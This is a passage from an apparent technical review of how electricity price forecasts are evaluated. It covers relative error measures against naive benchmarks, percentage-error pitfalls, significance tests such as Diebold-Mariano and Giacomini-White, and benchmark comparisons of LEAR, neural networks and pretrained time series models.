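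Within one market and one test period, changing the benchmark changes the rMAE but not the ranking of models, because every model's MAE is divided by the same number. The rMAE therefore ranks models exactly as the MAE does. Suppose a second model has an MAE of 10 over the four hours. The two models score 0.60 and 0.80 against the last-day naive, and 0.43 and 0.57 against the last-week naive, so the first model leads both times. Lago and colleagues give the unchanged ranking as a further reason for using the last-week naive.

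rMAEs with different denominators are not comparable. For example, the Irish study's rMAE of 0.61 is relative to yesterday's price, while the 0.60 that Lago and colleagues report for their best single neural network in Belgium is relative to last week's. A reader can convert one into the other only if the study also gives the MAE of both naive forecasts. In the four-hour example, the conversion is 0.60 × 12.5/17.5 = 0.43.

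The rMAE denominator can differ even when the software is the same. Harkin and Liu used the rMAE function from epftoolbox, the library that Lago and colleagues published. They set it to copy yesterday's price, although Lago and colleagues recommend last week's. The general formula in epftoolbox's *Accuracy Metrics* copies the price one step earlier, which for hourly prices is the previous hour's. Day-ahead bidders mostly don't know that price in time.

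Both errors also need to cover the same days. *Neural networks in day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2020) adds up both errors over the same 728 days. In Gani and colleagues' formula, the model's error starts on the first day of the test period, but the naive forecast's error starts a week later because the formula copies prices only from within that period. Their test lasted six months, so the missing week is about 4% of it. In a four-week test it would be a quarter. A price spike in the first week would raise the model's error, but the naive forecast's error for that week would not be counted.

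Missing forecasts cause a similar problem. If a model fails to deliver a forecast on the day of a spike, its MAE improves. *EnergyBench* therefore uses only the days when it scored both the model and the last-week naive forecast.

### Scaling by the training period or by the test period

The idea of dividing by a naive forecast's error became popular through a slightly different measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it because many common measures divide by numbers that can be zero. They tested measures on three ordinary series, among them the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation, which include zeros and negative values. The MASE was the only measure in their comparison that worked for all three. Its formula is

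MASE = MAE of the model in the test period / MAE of a naive forecast in the training period.

The training period is the data the researcher fits the model to, so the denominator is fixed before the test begins. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that the MASE is compatible with the standard statistical test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while several other measures aren't.

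Lago and colleagues argue against dividing by the naive forecast's training-period error when calculating MASE for electricity price forecasts, because models often have different calibration windows. Suppose two models both have a test MAE of 12 EUR/MWh. The first is calibrated on only the last 12 weeks, during which the naive forecast's MAE was 10, and the second on four years that include a crisis, during which it was 30. Their MASEs are 1.2 and 0.4, although their forecasts were equally accurate.

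Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's mean absolute error by the naive forecast's mean absolute error over the training period. When a model is refitted daily, its training window moves, so the denominator changes with every forecast. A forecast that averages several models with different windows has no single training period, so its MASE is undefined.

Lago and colleagues also point out that electricity prices behave differently from year to year. If the naive forecast's MAE was 40 in a spiky training period and 20 in a calm test period, a model with a test MAE of 22 has a MASE of 22/40 = 0.55, which looks excellent. But its rMAE is 22/20 = 1.10, so copying past prices would have been more accurate during the test.

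The rMAE avoids these problems because its denominator comes from the test period, which is the same for every model. Hyndman and Koehler object that relative measures of this kind require several forecasts of the same series. This matters when a researcher has only one forecast per series, but a year of hourly prices allows 8,760 forecasts.

### Combining ratios from several days or markets

The four-hour example covers one day. Suppose that a calm second day follows, on which the model has an MAE of 3 and the last-day naive an MAE of 2. There are two obvious ways to combine the days:

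- Dividing the totals gives (7.5 + 3)/(12.5 + 2) = 0.72, so the model is better than the copy.
- Averaging the two daily ratios, 0.60 and 1.50, gives 1.05, so the model is worse than the copy.

The results differ because averaging the ratios counts both days equally, while dividing the totals weights each day's ratio by the naive forecast's error that day. The first day therefore counts for 12.5/14.5, or 86%, of the weight in the second method. On the calm day, the model's error was only 1 EUR/MWh larger than the naive forecast's, but the ratio is 1.50 because the denominator is small.

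The rMAE is usually defined as the model's total absolute error divided by the naive forecast's. *EnergyBench* states that it aggregates errors before normalising them. The result reflects how much the model reduced the error, in euros per megawatt-hour, over the whole period, but volatile periods dominate it. The last four of Harkin and Liu's 11 quarters account for about two thirds of the best models' total error, so a single rMAE for the whole period would mostly describe the energy crisis. They report a separate rMAE for each quarter, which avoids this problem without the tiny denominators that single days can produce.

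Averaging MAEs across markets gives more weight to markets with large errors, so which model scores better can change when each market counts equally. In Gani and colleagues' 48-hour results, averaged over the five Australian regions, a network called Mamba had a lower MAE than one called CNN-LSTM (79.2 against 79.9 A$/MWh) but a higher rMAE (0.840 against 0.838). Mamba's biggest gain was in New South Wales, where errors were large, and its biggest loss was in Queensland, where they were smaller. The differences are so small that the two models are best regarded as about equally accurate.

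Taking an ordinary average of rMAEs from several markets also lets the choice of benchmark change the models' ranking, which it can't do within a single market. The next table shows this for two invented models in two markets.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE in market 1 and market 2 | 5 and 12 | 8 and 8 |
| rMAE against the last-week naive, whose MAEs are 10 and 10 | 0.50 and 1.20 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
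| Ordinary average | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| rMAE against the last-day naive, whose MAEs are 5 and 20 | 1.00 and 0.60 | 1.60 and 0.40 |
| Ordinary average | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean, with either benchmark | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Model B leads when the benchmark is last week's price, and model A leads when it is yesterday's. Model A ranks first with both benchmarks under the geometric mean, which for two markets is the square root of the product. Changing the benchmark multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so it can't alter the order.

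*fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks from many fields, uses the geometric mean for this reason. The geometric mean also lets halving the error in one market offset doubling it in another. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, while their ordinary average is 1.25. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) traces the recommendation to a 2013 paper by Davydenko and Fildes. *EnergyBench* also uses the geometric mean in its published tables, weighting each series equally, but its website also offers the ordinary average and the median.

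The geometric mean is unreliable when a ratio is close to zero, because that one ratio pulls the whole result towards zero. *fev-bench* limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100. *This Time is Different* (2025), which tests forecasts of computer monitoring data, takes series so flat that the naive forecast has no error and scores them separately, without dividing by that error. For electricity prices, the naive forecast's error is hardly ever zero over a year, but it can be close to zero for a day, which is another reason not to average daily ratios. In the two-day example, the geometric mean of the daily ratios is 0.95, between the other two results.

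### Why percentage errors fail near zero prices

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) can mislead when used to compare markets, because hours with prices near zero can dominate it. It divides each hour's absolute error by the absolute value of that hour's price and averages the results. In the four-hour example, the model's percentage errors are 6%, 50%, 9% and 5%, so its MAPE is 17.6%. The model missed by 10 EUR/MWh in both hour 2 and hour 3, but hour 2 counts more than five times as much because the price was 20 instead of 110. If the price had been 0.10 and the forecast 10.10, the same 10 EUR/MWh would have been an error of 10,000%. At a price of zero, the MAPE is undefined.

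Germany has many hours with prices around zero, which inflate MAPE. In the results of Lago and colleagues, the eight individual models had MAEs of about 3.6 to 4.3 EUR/MWh in the German market, but MAPEs of 83% to 133%. The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the absolute price and the absolute forecast, was only about 15% to 17% for the same forecasts.

Ranking models by MAPE instead of MAE also changed which one came first in four of the five markets. In France and Belgium, a version of LEAR, a linear regression that automatically drops unhelpful inputs, had the lowest MAPE, although all four neural networks had lower MAEs.

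The time of day can matter in the same way. In the Indian renewable auction, the model's MAE was lower in the solar hours than in the rest of the day (337.7 against 463.3 rupees/MWh), but its MAPE was higher (11.5% against 7.5%). Solar power lowers daytime prices, so a smaller error can be a larger percentage of the price. The model therefore seems to need the most improvement in the evening and night if judged by MAE, but in the daytime if judged by MAPE.

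The sMAPE is more stable, but it has its own problem with negative prices. The formula Lago and colleagues use takes absolute values in the denominator, so it can never exceed 200%. Their objection that the sMAPE's distribution has an undefined mean and infinite variance therefore can't be true of that formula. The objection fits versions without absolute values, which can even become negative, as Hyndman and Koehler note.

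The main difficulty with the sMAPE is that it reaches its limit of 200% whenever the price and the forecast have opposite signs, regardless of the size of the error. A forecast of 1 EUR/MWh for a price of −1 EUR/MWh gets the same sMAPE as a forecast of 100 EUR/MWh for a price of −300 EUR/MWh.

Gani and colleagues' results show how little information sMAPE gives about forecast errors when prices are negative. For these prices, their nine models' 24-hour forecasts had sMAPEs between 172% and 192%, all close to the maximum, while their MAEs differed much more clearly, from 69 to 89 A$/MWh. In Queensland, sMAPE was highest between 07:00 and 16:00, when solar power often pushes prices below zero, whereas MAE was highest between 16:00 and 20:30, when solar output fades and prices rise steeply.

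Dividing the MAE by the average price of the whole period avoids most of these problems. This gives 9.7% (7.5/77.5) in the four-hour example. Uniejewski and colleagues did this week by week in the comparisons described earlier, and it works as long as the average stays well above zero. It still doesn't show whether the prices were easy to forecast. Suppose higher fuel costs add 100 EUR/MWh to every actual price, copied price and model forecast in the example. The model's error as a share of the average price falls from 9.7% to 4.2%, and its MAPE falls from 17.6% to 4.6%, but its MAE is still 7.5 EUR/MWh and its rMAE against the last-day naive is still 0.60.

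## Is the difference in error more than chance?

A model with an MAE of 14 EUR/MWh did better than a naive forecast with 17 on the days tested. Another test period would have had different wind, outages and price spikes, and the gap might have been smaller or reversed. The two MAEs alone can't settle whether the model is better in general, because they don't show how much the gap varies from day to day. An average gap of 3 is convincing if the model won by 2 to 4 EUR/MWh every day, but it could easily be luck if the model won by 40 on some days and lost by 35 on others.

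Statisticians therefore work with the *loss differential*, which is the model's absolute error minus the naive forecast's for the same price. For a day-ahead auction it helps to average over the hours, which gives one number per day:

Δ(d) = 1/24 × Σ_h ( |P(d, h) − F_model(d, h)| − |P(d, h) − F_naive(d, h)| ).

A negative Δ(d) means the model was closer that day. The mean of Δ(d) over the test period is the difference between the two MAEs. Lago and colleagues add up the 24 errors instead of averaging them, which makes every Δ(d) 24 times larger but doesn't change the test result.

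### The Diebold-Mariano test, step by step

The usual test goes back to a 1995 paper by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It needs only the prices and the two sets of forecasts, so it works equally well whether a forecast comes from a neural network or copies an earlier price. In the invented ten-day example below, the first two rows give the daily mean absolute error of each forecast in EUR/MWh.

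| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 24 | 21 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| Model | 14 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Δ | −11 | −9 | −7 | +1 | +5 | +3 | −5 | −7 | −3 | +3 | −3 |

1. *Mean.* The average loss differential is −3, so the model's rMAE is 14/17 = 0.82.
2. *Variance.* The average squared distance of the ten values from −3 is 28.8.
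3. *Correlation in time.* Wins and losses come in runs, because the weather that makes a copied price wrong often lasts for days. Ten days in runs hold less information than ten unrelated days. The method of Newey and West (1987) corrects for this by adding the covariance between neighbouring days, which is 13.2 here. With a reach of one day it enters twice at half weight, so the corrected variance is 28.8 + 13.2 = 42.0.
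4. *Standard error.* This is √(42.0/10) = 2.05, the typical amount by which a ten-day mean would miss the long-run mean.
5. *Statistic.* −3/2.05 = −1.46.
6. *One-sided p-value.* If the two forecasts were equally accurate in the long run, the statistic would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, which falls below −1.46 about 7% of the time.

Researchers usually require a p-value below 5%, so the 18% lower error is not enough evidence that this model is better than the naive forecast. Ten days are too few to tell whether the two forecasts are equally good. Lago and colleagues recommend testing both whether the model is better and whether the naive forecast is better.

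Without the third step, the standard error is 1.70, the statistic −1.77 and the p-value 3.8%, which most papers would report as significant. The formula printed by Lago and colleagues omits this step because it divides by the ordinary standard deviation. El Mahtout and Ziel include it, with a reach of seven days to cover the weekly pattern, and add a correction for small samples. In the example, that correction shrinks the statistic by about 5% and replaces the normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one, which raises the p-value to about 10%.

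The p-value for the ten days is therefore 4%, 7% or 10%, depending on choices that many papers mention only in passing. The same happens with real data. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) tested one set of GDP forecasts with four versions of the standard error, and the p-value was around 5% with three of them and 19.2% with the fourth.

### One auction, 24 prices

A year of hourly prices has more than 8,700 loss differentials, but they are not separate cases for the test, because the forecaster predicts all 24 prices of a day at once from the same information. If the wind forecast for Tuesday is wrong, the price forecasts for most of Tuesday are wrong too.

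If any two hourly loss differentials from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, and different days are unrelated, the variance of the daily average is (1 + 23 × 0.5)/24 = 0.52 of the hourly variance. If the hours were independent, it would be 1/24 = 0.04. The 24 hours therefore give about as much information as two independent ones. A one-sided test at the 5% level that treats all 24 as independent makes the standard error 3.5 times too small, and would find a significant difference between two equally accurate forecasts about 32% of the time.

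Lago and colleagues describe two ways around this. Researchers can run 24 separate tests, one for each hour of the day, so that each test has one value per day, and count the hours in which one forecast is significantly better. Or they can run a single test on the daily sums of absolute errors, an approach that Lago and colleagues credit to *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018).

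The hourly tests show in which hours a model gains or loses, which a single p-value does not. But some hours will look significant by chance. If two forecasts are equally accurate, 24 tests at the 5% level produce 1.2 significant results on average, and the 96 tests that quarter-hourly prices now require produce 4.8. Three significant hours out of 24 are therefore weak evidence, especially since false positives tend to cluster in neighbouring hours. The daily test gives a single result, and because it uses summed errors, it weights each hour in the same way as the MAE.

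### Summing errors with their signs

The daily test works only if the researcher takes the absolute value of each hourly error before adding them up. Otherwise positive and negative errors cancel, and a forecast that misses four hours by +20, −20, +20 and −20 EUR/MWh looks better than one that is 2 EUR/MWh too high in each. Averaging the prices before calculating the errors causes the same problem.

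El Mahtout and Ziel's paper mistakenly defines a model's daily error as the sum of the 24 forecasts minus the sum of the 24 prices, and takes the absolute value only afterwards. If their software follows the printed formula, their p-values are for forecasts of the day's average price, while the MAEs in the same paper are for forecasts of single hours. A model could then test as significantly better despite having a worse MAE. The formula that Lago and colleagues use for their own results correctly takes the absolute value of each hour's error before summing.

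### Predicting which forecast will be better tomorrow

In the invented example, the model's wins come in runs, which suggests that a forecaster could predict when to trust it. Giacomini and White (2003) developed a test for this in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. Diebold and Mariano test the hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate on average. Giacomini and White test the stricter hypothesis that nothing known today helps predict which of the two will be more accurate next time.

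In the version for electricity prices, the researcher regresses each day's loss differential on a constant and on earlier loss differentials. Over the nine pairs of neighbouring days in the example, the regression gives

Δ(d) ≈ −0.1 + 0.55 × Δ(d−1).

The loss differential on day 10 was +3, so the prediction for day 11 is +1.6 and the forecaster would use the naive forecast. After a loss differential of −11, as on day 1, the prediction is −6.2 and the forecaster would use the model. Giacomini and White propose switching this way as a decision rule. To test whether the pattern is real, the researcher multiplies the number of pairs by the share of the squared loss differentials that the regression accounts for. The result is 9 × 0.45 = 4.1, and chance alone would produce a value at least as large about 13% of the time.

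The researcher may replace yesterday's loss differential with any variable known when the forecast is made, such as tomorrow's wind forecast. The test can only detect patterns related to the chosen variables.

A significant result can therefore mean either that the model is better on average or that it is better on some recognisable days and worse on others, with no advantage overall. Readers need the MAEs to tell which.

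A regression that includes last week's price contains the last-week naive forecast as a special case, in which the coefficient on that price is 1 and all the others are 0. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) notes that the Diebold-Mariano statistic breaks down for such nested models, but that Giacomini and White showed it to be valid when the researcher refits the model on a moving window. The window must have a limited length, so the result doesn't cover models that researchers refit on all past data.

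Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, object that the stricter hypothesis is almost never true. For squared errors, two different forecasts are equally accurate in this sense only if the expected price lies exactly halfway between them every day. This is implausible because market prices don't depend on the forecasters' estimation errors. We therefore learn little from rejecting the hypothesis, and they recommend testing for equal accuracy on average instead.

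They also found that the usual tests can reject equal accuracy too often. They simulated two forecasts that were equally accurate on average, with strongly lopsided errors and 1,000 observations. One forecast was the mean of the last three values and the other was always zero. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of the samples. The simplest form of the Giacomini-White test, which makes no correction for correlation in time, found one in 25%, and the Diebold-Mariano test with the Newey-West correction found one in 12%. The formula that Lago and colleagues print for the Diebold-Mariano test is nearly the same as this simplest Giacomini-White test. The simulation used squared errors, which exaggerate extreme values, so the distortion for absolute errors is probably smaller.

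A simpler method, which had a rate of 5.4%, splits the test period into a few long blocks, averages the loss differential within each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the block averages. In the invented example, two blocks of five days have averages of −4.2 and −1.8, which give a p-value of 12%. A real difference is hard to detect with so few blocks, but a researcher with two years of prices could use eight quarterly blocks.

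### Better on average or better in every hour

Each hour of a day-ahead forecast has its own horizon, so testing the 24 hours separately means testing 24 horizons. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, argues that separate tests at each horizon often contradict each other. One model may be significantly better two and five steps ahead, and the other three steps ahead. Over many horizons, even the true model would do worse at some horizon by chance.

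Quaedvlieg instead judges all horizons together, using one of two definitions. A model has *average* superior predictive ability if its expected loss, averaged over the horizons, is lower than the other model's, so better forecasts at one horizon can make up for worse ones at another. It has *uniform* superior predictive ability if its expected loss is lower at every horizon. The daily test on summed absolute errors tests for average superiority, with all hours weighted equally. The Spanish model described earlier had a 24% lower error than its naive benchmark over the whole day but a higher one in hour 19, so it could pass an average test but would be unlikely to pass a uniform one.

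For the uniform test, Quaedvlieg calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic for each horizon and uses the one where the model's advantage is weakest. Quaedvlieg sets the threshold for this statistic as if the two forecasts were equally accurate at all horizons. In that case the weakest of 24 results would usually favour the other forecast clearly, so even a small advantage in the weakest hour would be unusual, and the threshold is low.

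Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, showed that this threshold is too low. A model that is far better in 23 hours but only equal in one doesn't have uniform superiority. Its weakest result is then the ordinary statistic for that one hour, which exceeds a low threshold much too often. They proved that the correct threshold is the ordinary one, 1.645 at the 5% level. When they repeated part of Quaedvlieg's analysis of American economic data, superiority that had been significant in two series for every maximum horizon from 2 to 24 months remained significant only for the shortest.

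The corrected rule requires the model to be significantly better in each of the 24 hours. It needs no adjustment for the number of tests, because a lucky result in one hour isn't enough to pass. The rule is very demanding, and few models are likely to pass when it is applied to 96 quarter-hours.

### How long the test period has to be

Lago and colleagues recommend at least a year of test data instead of the common four weeks. Some of the neural network studies they reviewed used even less than four weeks, including one with two weeks and one with a single day. Apart from the reasons given in the first section, a long test period has a statistical advantage. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so a short test can confirm only large gains. If the loss differentials of the invented example kept the same variance and correlation over longer periods, the numbers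 would be:

| Test period | Standard error (EUR/MWh) | Smallest gain with p below 5% (EUR/MWh) | Gain as a share of the naive MAE of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.45 | 4.0 | 24% |
| 4 weeks | 1.22 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 52 weeks | 0.34 | 0.56 | 3% |
| 104 weeks | 0.24 | 0.40 | 2% |

Four weeks may be enough to show that a good model beats a copied price, but not to separate two good models.

When the test period is very short, it can be impossible to compute the test statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the estimated variance is often negative in small samples and at longer forecast horizons, which leaves no standard error to divide by. Some variance estimates, including Newey and West's, cannot be negative.

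Price spikes make chance harder to rule out. A model that beats the naive forecast by 0.5 EUR/MWh on 364 days and loses by 182 EUR/MWh on one day has no average advantage over the year. A test period that missed that day would show a steady gain of 0.5 EUR/MWh and a tiny p-value. The p-value reflects only the variation that occurred during the test, so no formula can correct for a *Dunkelflaute* (a spell of little wind and sun) that didn't happen. Even a full year of testing covers each season only once.

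Even a long test can hide changes in the forecasts' relative accuracy, because it reports an average over the whole period. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) points to a remedy, the *fluctuation test* that Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed in 2010. It moves a window of fixed length through the test period and looks for stretches in which one forecast was better. El Mahtout and Ziel used the augmented Dickey-Fuller test to check that their loss differentials are stationary, meaning that their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. That test detects series that wander without returning to a mean, but it is not designed to detect a model whose advantage halves from one year to the next.

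### Comparing many models at once

Suppose a researcher tries 20 designs, none of them truly better than the benchmark, and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one design looks significantly better is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Publishing only that design, with its p-value, would mislead readers even if every calculation were correct.

Papers that report all their models have a milder form of the problem. El Mahtout and Ziel test each of 18 models against each of the others, which takes 306 one-sided tests per market. If all 18 were equally accurate, about 15 of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. El Mahtout and Ziel mention the risk but don't correct for it, because doing so is "not common practice" in the field. The crudest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here would require p-values below 0.016%. Over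 two years, a model with half the error of a naive forecast would still be significantly better by this standard, but many of the small differences between good models would no longer be significant.

Halbert White proposed a better method in 2000, which *Forecasting* (2020) presents as a check on "data snooping". It compares the best of the competing models with the benchmark, allowing for how well the best of that many models would do by luck. According to *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, Peter Hansen showed in 2005 that White's test can be too cautious when some of the competitors are worse than the benchmark. Adding several poor models to the comparison can therefore make it harder for a good one to pass. Hansen's version reduces this effect.

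*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) adapts Hansen's test to loss differentials with infinite variance, which is relevant to prices with spikes. In the European auction, price limits keep the variance finite as long as the forecasts also stay within them, but the normal approximation may still be poor in a year with a handful of extreme days.

The *model confidence set* compares models without a benchmark. It starts with all the models and removes the significantly worse ones, leaving a group that contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If five models remain, we can't tell from the data which of them is best.

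### Significant gains and large gains

With enough test days, even a tiny advantage becomes statistically significant. In El Mahtout and Ziel's German results, the most accurate model had an MAE of 11.55 EUR/MWh and another of their combinations had 11.83. They report this 2.4% difference as significant. In the invented example, by contrast, an 18% reduction isn't significant.

A confidence interval shows both the size of a gain and its uncertainty. For the ten invented days, the 95% interval is −3 ± 1.96 × 2.05, so the model's long-run MAE could plausibly be between 7 EUR/MWh lower and 1 EUR/MWh higher than the naive forecast's. Over 52 weeks with the same average gain, the interval would run from 3.7 to 2.3 EUR/MWh lower.

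Whether a small gain in accuracy is worthwhile also depends on the computing it requires. Lago and colleagues argue that a slightly better forecast may not justify a more expensive computer, and that a model that takes more than 30 to 60 minutes to refit is unlikely to suit a daily auction. They therefore propose that a model that takes minutes should beat every established model, including the neural networks, while one that takes only seconds has to beat just the other fast models, such as LEAR.

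## How far do models beat the naive forecasts of next-day prices?

In most published tests, models that use forecasts of the next day's demand, wind and solar output have an MAE between a quarter and two thirds lower than a naive forecast's. Models that use only past prices tend to improve less on the naive forecast, and some large pretrained networks have done worse than a forecast that repeats the previous day's prices. The size of the improvement also depends on the naive rule, the market and the test years.

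### Models that use demand and weather forecasts

The usual reference point is a comparison by Lago and colleagues of two models that later studies still use as benchmarks. Its test periods ended between 2016 and 2018.

LEAR, short for lasso-estimated autoregressive, is a set of 24 linear regressions, one for each hour of the next day. Each regression can draw on 247 inputs:

- the 96 hourly prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier;
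- 144 hourly values of two explanatory inputs, such as forecasts of demand and wind output, for the target day, the day before it and the same day a week earlier;
- seven indicators for the day of the week.

An ordinary regression picks the coefficients θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. LEAR adds a penalty and minimises

Σ_d (P(d, h) − F(d, h))² + λ × Σ_i |θ_i|.

The second sum runs over all 247 coefficients, and λ sets how strongly the regression penalizes their size. An input stays in the regression only if it reduces the squared errors by more than it adds to the penalty, so many inputs drop out. The penalty makes short calibration windows possible, because eight weeks contain only 56 days, too few to determine 247 coefficients by ordinary regression. Before fitting, Lago and colleagues transform the prices with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like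 a logarithm for large prices but also works for zero and negative ones. This reduces the influence of spikes on the coefficients.

The other model is a neural network with two hidden layers that forecasts all 24 prices together. An automatic search, which takes about a day on a laptop, tries 1,500 combinations of inputs and network designs on data from before the test period. Lago and colleagues ran the search four times and got four different networks. They also fitted LEAR on calibration windows of 8 weeks, 12 weeks, 3 years and 4 years. The table gives the MAE of the best version of each model, with its rMAE against the last-week naive in brackets. MAEs are in EUR/MWh, or USD/MWh for PJM.

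| Market | Two-year test ending | Last-week naive | Best LEAR | Best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | December 2018 | 4.14 | 1.95 (0.47) | 1.72 (0.42) |
| PJM | December 2018 | 6.33 | 3.10 (0.49) | 2.96 (0.47) |
| Belgium | December 2016 | 10.16 | 6.59 (0.65) | 6.07 (0.60) |
| France | December 2016 | 7.33 | 4.25 (0.58) | 4.12 (0.56) |
| Germany | December 2017 | 9.12 | 3.93 (0.43) | 3.60 (0.40) |

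The naive forecast's MAE comes from dividing a model's MAE by its rMAE. For the German network, this is 3.601/0.395 = 9.12.

Most of the gain over the naive forecast is possible without a neural network. In Germany, the network cut the naive forecast's error by 5.5 EUR/MWh and LEAR cut it by 5.2. Across the five markets, LEAR achieved between 87% and 96% of the network's gain.

The table slightly overstates both models' accuracy, because it shows the best of four versions of each, and a forecaster can't know in advance which version that will be. In the Nordic market, the four networks had MAEs from 1.72 to 1.95, although they differed only because of randomness in the search. The worst was barely better than the best LEAR. Averaging the four versions' forecasts avoids having to choose, and for both LEAR and the networks it gave a lower MAE than the best single version in all five markets.

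The two lowest rMAEs were in Germany and the Nordic countries, the two markets where the inputs included a wind forecast. We would expect this if much of the gain comes from knowing about tomorrow's weather. But the markets also differ in other ways. Price spikes, which made every model less accurate, were very common in Belgium and France and rarer in Germany.

### The same benchmarks on recent prices

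El Mahtout and Ziel tested both benchmarks and several new models on German and Spanish prices from 16 January 2023 to 14 January 2025. Their naive forecast is the weekday rule. Besides past prices, the models use the forecasts and fuel prices listed earlier.

The simplest model is a linear regression with 15 inputs per hour. The better ones add a small neural network to a linear regression, so the network only has to learn what the regression misses. The researchers also combine ten versions of a model into one forecast, giving more weight to those that have recently done well. The table shows the MAE in EUR/MWh, with the rMAE in brackets.

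| | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday-rule naive | 36.5 | 31.0 |
| LEAR | 16.16 (0.44) | 13.24 (0.43) |
| Neural network from Lago and colleagues | 13.95 (0.38) | 12.54 (0.41) |
| Linear regression with 15 inputs | 13.86 (0.38) | 11.97 (0.39) |
| Best combination | 11.55 (0.32) | 10.79 (0.35) |

Surprisingly, a regression with 15 inputs beats LEAR, which has far more to choose from. This is probably partly because El Mahtout and Ziel train their regression on absolute errors, which is also how they score it, whereas LEAR minimises squared errors. In Germany, the regression's MAE is 14% lower than LEAR's, but its root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, is only 6% lower. LEAR might also have come closer if it had averaged forecasts from several calibration windows, as Lago and colleagues recommend, instead of using a single two-year window.

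The naive errors in the table, which come from dividing MAE by rMAE, look too high. Ciarreta and colleagues report a naive MAE of 25.29 EUR/MWh for Spain in 2022–2024, and their naive forecast should be slightly worse than the weekday rule because it copies Sunday's prices for Monday. If the naive MAE was about 31 in 2023 and 2024, as the table implies, it must have been about 14 in 2022 to give a three-year average of 25, which is hard to believe because 2022 was the year of the energy crisis. If the weekday rule's true error is smaller than the table shows, the rMAEs of El Mahtout and Ziel are too low. With a naive error of 25.29, the best Spanish model would have an rMAE of 0.43 instead of 0.35. The models' MAEs and their ranking wouldn't change.

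Another test by El Mahtout and Ziel covers the crisis in Germany. It includes no naive forecast, but it shows how much the errors changed and how easily the ranking of LEAR and the neural network reverses. The MAEs are in EUR/MWh.

| | January–August 2021 | September 2021 to mid-January 2023 | Mid-January 2023 to mid-January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |
| Neural network | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
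| Best combination | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 |

In the last of these periods the network did worse than LEAR, although it did better in the main test, which starts on the same day and runs a year longer. For the crisis test, El Mahtout and Ziel had less data and shortened the calibration windows of both models to a year. They also chose the network's design using earlier data. Either change could have hurt the network more than LEAR.

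### Past prices alone

The comparison with a naive forecast is fairer when the model also has only past prices. Hornek, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, using 2024 day-ahead prices for Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium. Once a day, they forecast prices for the next 24 hours. They compared three naive rules (last-value, last-day and last-week) with three statistical models, three machine learning models and 17 versions of foundation models from six families.

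A time series foundation model is a large neural network trained on a huge collection of series from many fields, such as weather, traffic and energy. It takes a stretch of recent prices and predicts the ones that follow, without first being fitted to the electricity market. Researchers call this *zero-shot* forecasting. Model families differ in how they process the numbers. Chronos-T5, for example, uses the design of a language model. It sorts prices into a fixed set of bins, treats each bin like a word and predicts the next word. The open models in the test had between 8 million and 500 million parameters, which are the values adjusted during training.

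Among the naive rules, the last-day naive had the lowest MAE in every country. No Chronos-T5 model beat it in Germany or any other country, except the largest one in Austria. Most of the other models were significantly better than the naive forecasts. Larger models weren't always more accurate, as the 500-million-parameter version of TimesFM did worse than the 200-million one.

The most consistent model was the statistical model MSTL (multiple seasonal-trend decomposition). It splits the price history into a slowly changing level, a daily pattern, a weekly pattern and a remainder. To forecast, it repeats the latest daily and weekly patterns and extends the rest. This is similar to the naive forecasts, but MSTL smooths each pattern over several days or weeks before repeating it. Like the four-week average described earlier, it therefore carries over less noise than a plain copy.

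In Germany, MSTL was significantly better than every other model except ElasticNet, a penalised linear regression similar to LEAR but without explanatory inputs, and one version of Chronos-Bolt, a newer and more accurate successor to Chronos-T5. Hornek and colleagues write in their abstract that no foundation model significantly beat MSTL, but in their detailed results the same Chronos-Bolt version did so in France. This single success is no evidence that the foundation models were better, because the paper tested 17 of them in five countries at a lenient 10% significance threshold. If all 17 had been exactly as accurate as MSTL, about eight of the 85 tests would have been significant by luck.

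The set-up favoured MSTL in one respect, because Hornek and colleagues fitted it to 12 weeks of prices but gave the foundation models only the most recent week. MSTL could thus average the pattern of 12 Mondays, while a foundation model had only one. A longer history might have improved the foundation models, and Hornek and colleagues suggest varying its length in future work.

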